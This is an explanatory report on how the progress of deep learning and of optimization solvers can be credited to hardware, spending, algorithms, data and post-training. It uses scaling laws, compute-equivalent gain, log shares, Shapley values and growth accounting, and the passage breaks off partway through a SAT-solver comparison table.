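# How much of deep learning's progress came from hardware, algorithms, data and post-training

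## What is being divided up, and in what units

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses large artificial neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, example by example, until the network's outputs fit the data. Since 2012, neural networks have gone from labelling photographs to holding conversations, writing software and proving theorems. Over the same years, chip makers produced faster chips, and AI developers bought far more of them. Researchers found better network designs and training methods, and assembled larger and cleaner collections of text and images. Developers also began to refine their models after the main training run. Comparing how much each of these changes contributed requires a common unit, and most researchers use training compute.

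### Loss, benchmarks and FLOP

Language models are the clearest case. In pre-training, its main training run, a language model processes a very large body of text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how far off those probabilities were. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, averaged over the text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, gives the same information in a form that is easier to interpret. A perplexity of 40 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

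Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that perplexity depends on the dataset and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts the text into tokens. So perplexities from different texts or different tokenizers are not comparable.

Benchmarks are sets of test questions or tasks, usually scored by the percentage of right answers. They are closer than perplexity to what users care about, but each has its own scale. Ten more points on a hard mathematics test may be a much bigger step than ten more points on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and there is no obvious way to convert either into lower perplexity. Because of this problem, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) translates every improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced the same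 gain.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed.) A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. For another model's training run, Davidson and colleagues put the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 chip at 312 trillion operations per second and assume that the run achieves half of that. At that rate, a single A100 would take about 64 years to train GPT-3.

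### The scaling law

Loss falls as compute rises, and over a wide range it falls along a smooth curve:

L = E + kC^(−a)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to actual training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself and which no amount of training removes. The formula condenses one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where A/N^α shrinks as the model grows and B/D^β shrinks as the training text grows. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) start from this earlier form in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, derives the compute-only version by fixing 6ND at the compute budget, choosing the N and D that minimize the loss, and substituting them back in. The reducible part of the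 loss is then a power law in C, with a = αβ/(α + β).

Each further reduction in loss takes much more compute than the last. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models of a modern design and fitted E = 1.9, k = 86.2 and a = 0.093. Solving their curve for compute at loss steps of 0.5 gives the following.

| Loss | Perplexity | Compute needed (FLOP) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
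| 4.7 | 110 | 1.0 × 10^16 | – |
| 4.2 | 67 | 8.4 × 10^16 | 8.3 |
| 3.7 | 40 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 14 |
| 3.2 | 25 | 3.9 × 10^19 | 33 |

The same drop in loss takes eight times the compute at the top of the table and 33 times at the bottom, though the last two rows are extrapolated beyond the largest training runs used for the fit. Halving the gap between the loss and the irreducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute from any starting point.

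That figure is sensitive to the exponent. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of about 0.154, the same halving takes only about 90 times the compute. They used a different dataset and tokenizer, so the difference is weak evidence about whose models were better. But the accuracy of any conversion from loss to compute depends on the accuracy of the curve used.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

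Suppose someone now finds a better method. Davidson and colleagues measure its worth in four steps:

1. Train a model the old way with compute C and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and the improvement, and record the better performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old way would need to match that better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The result is the compute-equivalent gain. On the curve above, the old method needs 10^16 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.7. If a new method reaches the same loss with a quarter of that, 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP, its gain is 4.

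A developer can use the gain to save compute or to train a better model. Using the full 10^16 FLOP with the new method gives the same result as using 4 × 10^16 FLOP with the old one, and the loss drops from 4.7 to about 4.36. The larger figure is the effective compute, which is physical compute (the operations the chips actually performed) multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods in use. A fourfold gain from better methods therefore counts the same as a fourfold increase in physical compute. Physical compute alone cannot explain how well a model performs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test.

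The example assumed that the gain is 4 everywhere along the curve. Such an improvement is scale-invariant, and it shifts the whole curve sideways on a graph with compute on a logarithmic axis. Other improvements make the curve steeper, so the gain grows with the size of the run. The standard example is the replacement of the LSTM, a network design that processes text one token after another, by the Transformer, the 2017 design that nearly all current language models use. Gundlach and colleagues found that their LSTMs needed 7.9 times the compute of their Transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times to reach a loss of 4.4. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an advance compute-dependent if it brings little benefit, or some harm, at the starting level of compute and a large benefit above it.

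When the gain from an improvement depends on scale, a single number is incomplete without the compute at which it holds. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Davidson and colleagues note that when the gain varies with scale, how much more compute the old method would need differs from how much less the new one needs, because the two quantities refer to different points on the curves. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, that effective compute reduces all of this to one dimension, but they use it anyway, partly because the major AI laboratories plan with it. That seems reasonable for rough accounting, but not for any claim that depends on a factor of two or three.

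### Seven categories

Physical compute is the product of the money a developer spends on chip time, the peak number of operations each dollar buys, and utilization, which is the share of that peak the run achieves. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. Lu proposes a similar chain of factors but calls it only heuristic, because the terms interact strongly in practice. Seven categories cover these factors.

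| Category | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Peak operations per second for a given price | A new chip generation that doubles the speed at the same cost |
| Money spent on chips | How many chips run, and for how long | Roughly $50 million of compute for GPT-4 |
| Systems efficiency | How fully and how quickly a run uses its chips | FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the Transformer's main calculations |
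| Architecture | The design of the network | From LSTM to Transformer |
| Optimizer and recipe | The rule for adjusting parameters, the schedule, and the split between model size and data | From plain stochastic gradient descent to AdamW |
| Data quality | The selection and cleaning of the training text | From OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb |
| Post-training | What developers do to the model after pre-training | InstructGPT, a GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions |

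FlashAttention saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, so its benefit doesn't show up in a FLOP count. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters based on its errors on each batch of data, and in one small test by Gundlach and colleagues the older rule needed 1.67 times the compute of AdamW. The two datasets, OpenWebText and UltraFineWeb, come from Patel and Han (2026), *pretraining progress is mostly data*. OpenWebText, from 2019, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on scrapes of the whole web, which its makers filtered with a classifier, a small program that predicts which pages will improve a model. InstructGPT was produced by two rounds of extra training, first on human demonstrations of how to follow instructions and then on human ratings of the model's answers.

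The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says improvements increasingly come from post-training, meaning techniques that developers apply after the initial training. These include letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. The report adds that more computing power in the initial training still helps.

### Cheaper results and new results

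An improvement can have an efficiency component and a capability component. The efficiency component is the reduction in compute needed to get a result that was already achievable. The capability component consists of results that the old method did not reach with any amount of compute that anyone tried. A larger run of the old method might have reached those results, but usually nobody has tried one.

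Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, shows the difference between gains in efficiency and gains in capability. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and was trained with about 3% as much compute. This is a roughly thirtyfold gain in efficiency, if BERT's own training is excluded, but no advance in capability, since BERT was already better. *GATE* notes that effective compute does not distinguish between making existing AI capabilities more efficient and adding new ones, and the first may well be progressing faster.

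Compute starts to fail as a unit for measuring the capability component. If the old method levels off below the target, no amount of extra compute closes the gap, and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. This often happens with tool use. For example, software that lets a language model act inside the video game Minecraft allows it to do something the model cannot do at all on its own, and Davidson and colleagues decline to estimate a gain for such cases. Where the gain can be estimated, it can vary widely with the test. For Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and other tools, they found a compute-equivalent gain of more than 20 on factual, mathematical and calendar questions and no significant gain in translation. A very high figure may mean that the enhancement is excellent, or only that extra training compute does little for that particular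 test.

### What "algorithmic progress" covers

The literature uses "algorithmic progress" in at least two ways. The most familiar estimate in the field, from Anson Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. They count better data as algorithmic progress and leave out post-training. Gundlach and colleagues define an algorithm by its architecture and training recipe, and ran no experiments on datasets. Ho's own view, given in Epoch AI's newsletter, is that the phrase is probably a misnomer when it includes data, because data may account for most of the gain.

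Here, "software progress" means everything that lowers the training compute needed for a given result, including both algorithms and data. "Algorithmic progress" means improvements in architecture, optimizer and recipe, but not data. When a source reports "algorithmic progress", this report uses whichever of the two terms fits what the source measured. Agreement between published rates is weak evidence until one has checked that they measure the same thing. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three rates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, and argues that they match by coincidence, because two concern training a model and the third concerns running one.

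The question is which of the seven categories drove most of the gains since 2012, and at what scale of compute. Scale matters because an improvement like the Transformer helped developers with large compute budgets far more than those with small ones. The factors also multiply, so even good measurements of every factor would not yield percentages without a rule for sharing the credit. One such rule is Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added.

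## How credit is divided when the factors multiply

Suppose a calculation runs 1,000 times faster than it did twenty years ago because the computer is 20 times faster and the program, run on the same machine, is 50 times faster. Researchers have measured gains of about this size for some optimization software. The two gains multiply to give 1,000, but hardware's share of the credit depends on how one counts.

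If the old speed is 1, the new computer and the new program together add 999. The new computer alone adds 19 and the new program alone adds 49. The remaining 931, or 93% of the total, appears only when the new program runs on the new computer.

The credit then depends on the order of the changes. If an office buys the computer first, its speed rises from 1 to 20, then to 1,000 when it installs the program, and hardware gets credit for 2% of the gain. If it installs the program first, its speed rises from 1 to 50, then to 1,000 when it buys the computer, and hardware gets credit for 95%. Both figures are correct. Banks face the same problem when they compare two runs of a forecast, and *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that whatever order the inputs are switched in, their contributions add up exactly to the gap.

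### Log shares

Logarithms remove the dependence on order because they turn multiplication into addition: log 1,000 = log 20 + log 50. A factor's log share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain. Hardware gets log 20 / log 1,000, or 43%, and software gets 57%.

Ho and colleagues use logs to divide the overall progress of language models since 2014 between compute and software. They estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold and that the gain from software was about 22,000-fold. Those round figures give log shares of 58% and 42%, though the researchers describe the compute share as "slightly under two-thirds". They also estimate that the Transformer was worth about a sevenfold increase in compute. In logs, that is 20% of the software gain, but 8% of all growth in effective compute, including chips and spending.

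Log shares are valid only if each factor multiplies the result by the same amount regardless of the others. The new program has to be 50 times faster on the new computer as well as on the old one. This can fail even for modest changes to a single network design. Gundlach and colleagues found that the combined gain from such changes was smaller than the product of the separate gains. The factors also must not overlap, as they would if someone counted better utilization under both chips and software.

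The convention also treats equal ratios as equal achievements, so going from a speed of 1 to 10 counts as much as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second step adds 100 times as much speed. This suits language models fairly well, because multiplying compute by a fixed factor shrinks the reducible loss by a fixed fraction. But it is a poor measure for a user who needs a speed of 500 and has no use for either improvement alone.

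### When the gain depends on scale

Now suppose a new training method is worth 8 times the compute at the old scale and 350 times at the new scale, where physical compute is a million times larger. Effective compute, measured in units of the old method, has grown 350 million-fold. Taking logs no longer determines how to divide the credit, because the method's multiplier differs between the two scales.

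| Order of introduction | Method's log share | Compute's log share |
|---|---|---|
| Method first, then compute | 11% | 89% |
| Compute first, then method | 30% | 70% |
| Average of the two (Shapley) | 20% | 80% |

If the method is added first, its share of the total gain is log 8 / log 350,000,000, or about 11%. If it is added last, its share is log 350 / log 350,000,000, or about 30%. The 19-point difference comes from a factor of about 44 (350/8) that requires both the method and the large computer.

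The example is only slightly stylized. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate over several orders of magnitude of compute, from their 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM in small training runs to a 352-fold gain at the compute of large models in 2023. The 7.9-fold gain includes refinements made after 2017, while the 352-fold gain covers only the switch from the LSTM to an early form of the Transformer, so the effect of scale is if anything larger than the comparison suggests. Their finding that the switch accounts for 72% of the software gain, measured in logs, applies at the compute of large models in 2023 and not to small models.

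### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed a general rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, brought it into the study of AI progress. Written out, a factor's average contribution over all possible orders is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

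Here n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out factor i. |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the result when only those factors have their new values. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i, and the second is what factor i adds to the result when it joins them.

Effective compute grows by 0.90 powers of ten with the scale-dependent method alone, 6.00 with compute alone and 8.54 with both. The method adds 0.90 if it comes first and 8.54 − 6.00 = 2.54 if it comes last. The average is 1.72, which is 20% of 8.54.

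Four conditions, or axioms, single out this rule:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the total gain.
- **Symmetry:** two factors that make the same difference to every combination get the same credit.
- **Null player:** a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** if the result is the sum of two results, a factor's credit is the sum of its credits for each.

No other rule satisfies all four. They are reasonable conditions, but they do not make the answer a fact about causes.

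The average hides the size of the joint gain. When several factors produce a gain only in combination, the Shapley value divides that gain equally among them, as *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) explains. In the computer example, counted in added speed, each factor gets 465.5 of the joint gain of 931, and hardware ends up with 48.5% of the total gain. The equal split can produce odd results. If one factor doubled speed and another multiplied it by a million, the doubling would get 25% of the credit counted in added speed, but less than 5% counted in logs.

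Shapley shares also depend on how finely one divides the factors. If we treat the 50-fold software gain as two factors, a fivefold gain and a tenfold gain, hardware's Shapley share of the added speed drops from 48.5% to 37%, while its log share stays at 43%. The hardware gain itself is the same in both cases.

The Shapley value also gives every order equal weight. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) treats this as one choice among many weightings, and quotes Shapley's description of his value as an assessment based on "ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". The history of AI, however, is known. Suppose that the gain from the new method rises smoothly with compute. Strict chronological accounting gives the method 14% of the total, measured in logs, if researchers introduced it after compute had grown tenfold, and 27% if they introduced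 it after 100,000-fold growth. In either case, any later increase in the method's gain counts as a contribution of compute, because compute is what changed.

An alternative is to leave the joint gain undivided. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) argues for this using the example of instant coffee, which requires both powder and water. A decomposition that adds factors in sequence would credit the pleasure of drinking the coffee to whichever ingredient was added last. For the scale-dependent method, leaving the joint gain undivided gives 11% for the method alone, 70% for compute alone and 19% for the two together. This is more informative than 20% for the method and 80% for compute, but unfortunately few estimates are presented this way.

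Part of the reason may be the cost of the training runs. With n factors there are 2ⁿ combinations of old and new. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026), a medical statistics paper, needed 128 combinations for seven groups of factors. For AI, each combination would require one or more training runs. Erdil and Besiroglu, and later Ho and colleagues, instead fitted a formula to published results and used it to calculate the missing combinations. The accuracy of their Shapley shares therefore depends on how well the formula captures the interactions between factors.

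### Software progress as a residual

So far we have treated the gain from software as known, but researchers studying published models usually infer it. They estimate how much performance improved, subtract the part that more compute can explain, and attribute the rest to software.

Economists call this procedure growth accounting. Robert Solow's 1957 version takes the growth of an economy's output and subtracts the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of total cost. The remainder is the Solow residual, which economists usually read as technical progress. Cost shares are justified as weights if a firm minimizes its costs and doubling all inputs doubles output, because the percentage rise in output from 1% more of an input then equals that input's share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning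 to AI research. In estimates of AI performance, however, cost shares don't give the weight on compute, which has to come from a scaling curve or a regression.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write the residual out:

g_A = g_Y / ε − g_C

Here g_A, g_Y and g_C are the growth rates of software efficiency, performance and training compute. They measure performance by the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The elasticity ε is the percentage rise in that horizon from 1% more compute with the method unchanged. They estimated it within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share a training method. Their residual is about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95%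 interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

That interval is wide because software is credited with whatever growth compute doesn't explain, so a moderate error about compute's effect becomes a large error about software. If the horizon doubles every seven months and compute grows fourfold a year, their estimated elasticity of 0.454 leaves a residual of 3.4-fold a year for software. With an elasticity of 0.6 the residual would be 1.8-fold, and with 0.35 it would be more than 7-fold.

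*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) estimates the contribution of algorithms to office work by subtracting the contribution of compute from the total gain. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, all but a control group with help from one of 13 language models. A year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8.3%. A tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6%, so compute growth of roughly sixfold a year would explain 4.8 percentage points. Merali attributes the other 3.5 points to algorithms and calls them "effectively the Solow residual of AI production". The abstract gives compute 56% of the credit and algorithms 44%, while the discussion gives 58% and 42%, which match the rounded figures.

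That split is very uncertain. The p-value on the compute slope is about 0.31, so the experiment does not establish that the slope differs from zero. The 95% interval is consistent with compute explaining none of the gain or all of it. The regression on compute also leaves out the release date. Since newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, the compute slope probably includes some of the benefit of better methods. Merali's residual also includes what users learned about working with the models, which is not an algorithmic improvement.

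Every residual includes errors and omissions of this kind. If the analyst leaves out the training compute of a distilled model's teacher, the gains from that compute are counted as software progress. So are gains that come from researchers gradually adopting more favourable test procedures. Another omission is that language models have gained access to more of the preceding text when they predict a token. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that this alone may have lowered loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as software progress did. Longer context can reasonably be counted as software, but it differs from making the same prediction with less compute.

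The residual measures a real cause only if the analyst has counted all the relevant inputs and measured performance the same way throughout. The estimated effect of compute must also come from models that use the same methods, and it must hold at the scales in question. Cunningham and colleagues add that software and compute must affect performance only through their product. If the gain from software grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the analyst cannot infer the effect of software from a curve for compute.

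Dividing the credit also requires that models with more compute or data not have systematically better or worse methods for reasons the analyst cannot see. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) examines this condition for the size of the training data. The fitted exponent for data is about 0.04, apparently far below what experiments with fixed algorithms find, so the regression seems to understate the return to data and credit too much to software. The *Note* gives a first-pass estimate that the rate of software progress is overstated by about a factor of nine. This is the opposite of the bias one would expect if the firms with the largest datasets also had the best algorithms, as they may well do. The correction is fragile, however. Ho and colleagues, whose fit has an exponent of 0.04, suggest that their scaling exponents may differ from those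 in experiments because most of their models lie in a range of compute where the rival curves have similar slopes.

### Loss, speed or test score

The shares depend on the metric, even when nobody disputes the facts. The table shows hardware's share of the improvement for a language model that starts at 10^16 FLOP, using the earlier example in which chips supply 20 times the physical compute and better methods are worth a further 50-fold increase. The rows for loss and perplexity use the scaling curve of Gundlach and colleagues, extended beyond the runs they fitted.

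| Measure of improvement | Hardware first | Hardware last | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 2% | 95% | 48% |
| Logarithm of effective compute | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Loss | 51% | 36% | 43% |
| Perplexity | 67% | 22% | 45% |
| A test that needs 100 times the effective compute | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| A test that needs 30 times the effective compute | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Hardware gets more credit when it is added last if progress is measured in raw effective compute, but more when it is added first if progress is measured in loss or perplexity. Early reductions in loss and perplexity are easier to achieve, and the factor added first gets credit for them. *Technical Note* (2020), a paper on game-theoretic interactions, calls an interaction positive when two players contribute more together than separately, and negative when they contribute less. By this definition, the same two improvements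 interact positively in effective compute and negatively in loss and perplexity.

The division of credit is least stable when the outcome is a pass-or-fail test. If the test needs 30 times the compute, better methods alone are enough to pass and better chips alone are not, so hardware gets no credit, whichever factor is added first. If it needs 100 times the compute, passing requires both, and the Shapley value divides the credit equally.

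Real benchmarks are less abrupt, but they have the same weakness. Erdil and Besiroglu note that algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy, because even an early model soon reaches it with a larger budget, but get almost all the credit when the target is so hard that an early model might never reach it. They show that the choice of target could change one earlier estimate of the pace of progress in image recognition about tenfold.

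Ho and colleagues calculate the shares both ways. Measured in logs, compute accounts for 58%. In their Shapley analysis of perplexity, more compute and data account for 60% to 95% of the improvement, depending on which two models they compare. The pairs of models also differ in how much their compute grew, so the choice of metric doesn't fully explain the gap.

### Factors that enable one another

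Some methods work only on certain hardware. Suppose that a new chip is 20 times faster with the old software, and that a new method makes no difference on the old chip but speeds up the new one by another factor of 10. On a log scale, the method gets 0% of the credit if it is added before the chip and 43% if it is added after. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, gives it 22%. A chip designer could fairly object that the method is useless without the chip, and the method's inventor could reply that most owners of the chip would otherwise have left much of its speed unused.

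This is close to what happened in deep learning. Erdil and Besiroglu distinguish methods that are better at any scale from methods adapted to larger or more parallel hardware. Recent network designs rely heavily on matrix multiplications that many processors can carry out at once, which would have been of little use on a machine that did them one at a time. They also cite an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature Transformer for images the same compute as a 1989 network that read handwritten digits, and the Transformer performed poorly. Someone who tested the design at that scale would have had good reason to drop it.

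Compute may also cause software progress, because researchers need it for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues model this with an equation from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

A is software efficiency and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ determines how much discovery speeds up when experimental compute increases, and β determines how much harder ideas become to find. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for this ratio at OpenAI. If experimental and training compute grow at the same rate, software's log share of the growth in effective compute would then be about 49%. In this model, however, software progress slows toward zero if compute stops growing, so the 49% share can't be used to estimate what would have happened with less compute.

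Their model deliberately uses experimental compute as the only input to research, an assumption they acknowledge is contestable. When they add human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of compute lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small, but it depends on the same uncertain estimates.

### Inputs that rise together

Statistical studies face a problem that no rule for sharing credit can solve. Suppose that performance P depends on the logarithm of compute C and on the date t, which stands in for better methods:

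P = k log C + bt

If every developer increases compute at the same steady rate, then log C = c + gt, and so P = kc + (kg + b)t. Because log C and t are collinear, we can estimate the sum kg + b from the data, but not kg and b separately. A large effect of compute with no software progress fits exactly as well as a small effect of compute with rapid software progress.

The split can be estimated because some models depart from the trend, mainly large models from early years and small models from recent ones. But these models may also be unusual in other ways. A small recent model, for example, may have been trained on a larger model's outputs, or on much more text for its size.

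*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a regression of this form, with a common capability scale as the measure of performance. It implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 20-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 7-fold to 40-fold. The paper cautions that software improvements and compute are probably too closely correlated for the regression to separate them easily, and uses the result mainly as a check on other methods. This correlation widens the interval, but the interval does not account for better-funded developers also having better methods.

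The same difficulty occurs within software progress. Ho and colleagues tried to separate methods that make better use of a model's parameters from methods that make better use of its training data. Neither rate of improvement was statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When resampling the data raised one estimate, it tended to lower the other, so they could estimate the combined rate much more precisely than either part.

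Credit is even harder to divide when a method's gain depends on scale, because growth in compute can then look like a series of discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in the compute of notable models. At that rate, the method whose gain rises from 8 to 350 over a million-fold increase in compute would appear to improve by 47% every year for about a decade, even with no further inventions. A regression on dates would count this as steady software progress. Shapley values would not correct the error, because they are calculated from the fitted effects. *Measuring Variable Importance* shows that when researchers instead apply Shapley values directly to the variation in correlated data, even a variable that has no effect on the outcome can receive credit.

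Researchers can separate the effect of a new method from the effect of more compute by running controlled experiments, in which they train both an old and a new method at several levels of compute. Such experiments are expensive at the scale of the largest models, so most evidence about that scale comes from extrapolation or published results.

### Questions to ask of a percentage

Anyone who reads that "X% of progress came from algorithms" should ask:

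1. Is it a percentage of loss, test points, speed or the logarithm of effective compute?
2. Which models does the claim compare, and how much compute did they use?
3. Does "algorithms" include better data, longer context and post-training?
4. How large was the gain that required several factors at once, and who got the credit for it?
5. Did anyone measure the contribution of algorithms, or is it what remained after subtracting compute?
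6. If it is a remainder, did the estimated effect of compute come from models with the same methods?
7. Which models in the data had unusually high or low compute for their date, and what else was unusual about them?
8. Would the new methods have worked, or would anyone have found them, without the larger computers?

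## Old and new solvers on old and new computers

The 20-fold faster computer and the 50-fold faster program in the earlier example come from research on optimization software. Researchers in this field can time old and new programs on old and new computers, an experiment that is hard to arrange for neural networks. They can do this because many of the old programs still exist, a few of the old computers still work, and the right answer to a given problem never changes.

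Researchers call these programs solvers, and this section covers three kinds of problem they solve. In a linear program, the solver finds the quantities that make some total, such as cost, as low or as high as possible, where the total is a weighted sum of the quantities and each limit applies to such a sum. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities must also be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline flies. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, the solver determines whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true.

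### Linear and mixed-integer programs, 2001 to 2020

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran solvers from about 2001 and about 2020 on the same modern eight-core desktop computer. One commercial solver can be 1,000 times faster than another on the same problem, and which one is fastest varies by problem. They therefore defined a "virtual best" solver for each generation, whose time on each problem is that of the fastest real solver. The old one combines CPLEX, Xpress and, for linear programs, MOSEK. The new one combines later versions of these with two newer solvers, Gurobi and COPT.

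The tests used 60 linear programs, mostly from public benchmarks, and 339 mixed-integer programs from three editions of MIPLIB, a public library of such problems. Koch and colleagues left out problems that were too quick to time, and mixed-integer programs that even the new solvers could not finish in six hours.

The speed-ups varied so much that the choice of average matters. If three problems become 1, 10 and 1,000 times faster, the ordinary average is 337, nearly all of it from the third problem. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product, is 21.5. Koch and colleagues used the shifted geometric mean, which for running times t₁ to tₙ usually takes this form:

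[(t₁ + s)(t₂ + s) … (tₙ + s)]^(1/n) − s

Here s is a fixed number of seconds. Without it, a drop from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds would count as much as a drop from 1,000 to 100 seconds. With s set to 10 seconds, the first drop hardly counts.

On the problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours, the new solvers were about 9 times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs. To measure the hardware, Koch and colleagues ran old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern machine. The modern machine was on average 21 times faster on 33 linear programs, ranging from 16 to almost 47 times. On 16 network-flow problems it was 20 times faster, but only about half that when other work kept all its cores busy. With a hardware factor of 20, the total speed-up is about 180 times for linear programs and 1,000 times for mixed-integer programs. On a log scale,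 algorithms account for 42% of the speed-up for linear programs and 57% for mixed-integer programs, which were the basis of the earlier example.

The new solvers do not run on old 32-bit computers, so one of the four combinations is missing, and the experiment cannot show whether they would be 50 times faster there too. The software factor also includes some gains from hardware. The new solvers could use up to eight cores, while the old ones, apart from one method for linear programs, could use only one. Extra cores barely speed up the old solvers, so they have little effect on the hardware factor, and any speedup they give the new solvers is counted in the software factor.

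Koch and colleagues also compared old solvers on the old computer with new solvers on the new one for nine selected mixed-integer programs, and found total speed-ups from 33 to almost 44,000. The speed-ups vary so much because of the way these solvers search. A solver first ignores the whole-number condition. If the answer is 2.6 planes, it splits the problem in two, one part with at most 2 planes and one with at least 3, and treats each part the same way. It discards any part that cannot beat the best whole-number answer so far. Each part is a node, and much of the progress has come from needing fewer nodes. In the most extreme case, the old solver took 32 hours and 28,354 nodes, while the new one took 2.7 seconds and a single node.

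This kind of progress now partly limits how much solvers gain from new hardware. New chips mainly add cores, which let a solver process many nodes at once, but a solver with few nodes has little work to divide among them. Koch and colleagues note that hardware and algorithms used to reinforce each other more than they do now.

### Problems the old solvers never finished

The 50-fold figure is an average over only 105 of the 339 mixed-integer programs. The old solvers failed on the rest, even with a modern computer and 24 hours per problem. In the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, they failed on 149 of 240 problems (62%), which the new solvers solved in a geometric mean of 104 seconds. The 50-fold average therefore leaves out the problems on which software improved most.

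One could include the failures by pretending the old solver finished at the time limit, or at some multiple of it. Koch and colleagues tried this on the 2017 problems.

| Time limit | Time counted for a failure | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 37 |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 226 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 335 |
| 24 hours | 240 hours | 1,647 |
| 24 hours | 2,400 hours | 8,125 |

The result depends almost entirely on the rule. They therefore report the 50-fold speed-up and the 62% separately, which seems right.

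Faster computers would have made few of these problems solvable with the old software. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, and only those would have come under a two-hour limit on a machine 12 times faster. The new software solved all 234 mixed-integer programs on which the old software had failed. The problems were selected so that the new solvers would succeed, but the selection did not require the old ones to fail. By contrast, the old solvers eventually finished every linear program in the test when given enough time and memory, so better hardware could largely substitute for better software on linear programs.

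Some biases overstate algorithmic progress. Developers have tuned recent solvers on MIPLIB problems, and the linear programs in the test are ones that gave existing solvers trouble. Koch and colleagues still believe that their averages considerably understate algorithmic progress. The case for this is strong for mixed-integer programs but weaker for linear programs, since the old solvers finished 56 of the 60 within a day.

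### All four combinations for SAT

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran all four combinations of old and new solvers and computers. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one had an Intel Xeon from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems from a standard set built from earlier SAT competitions. The table gives the number of problems solved.

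| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
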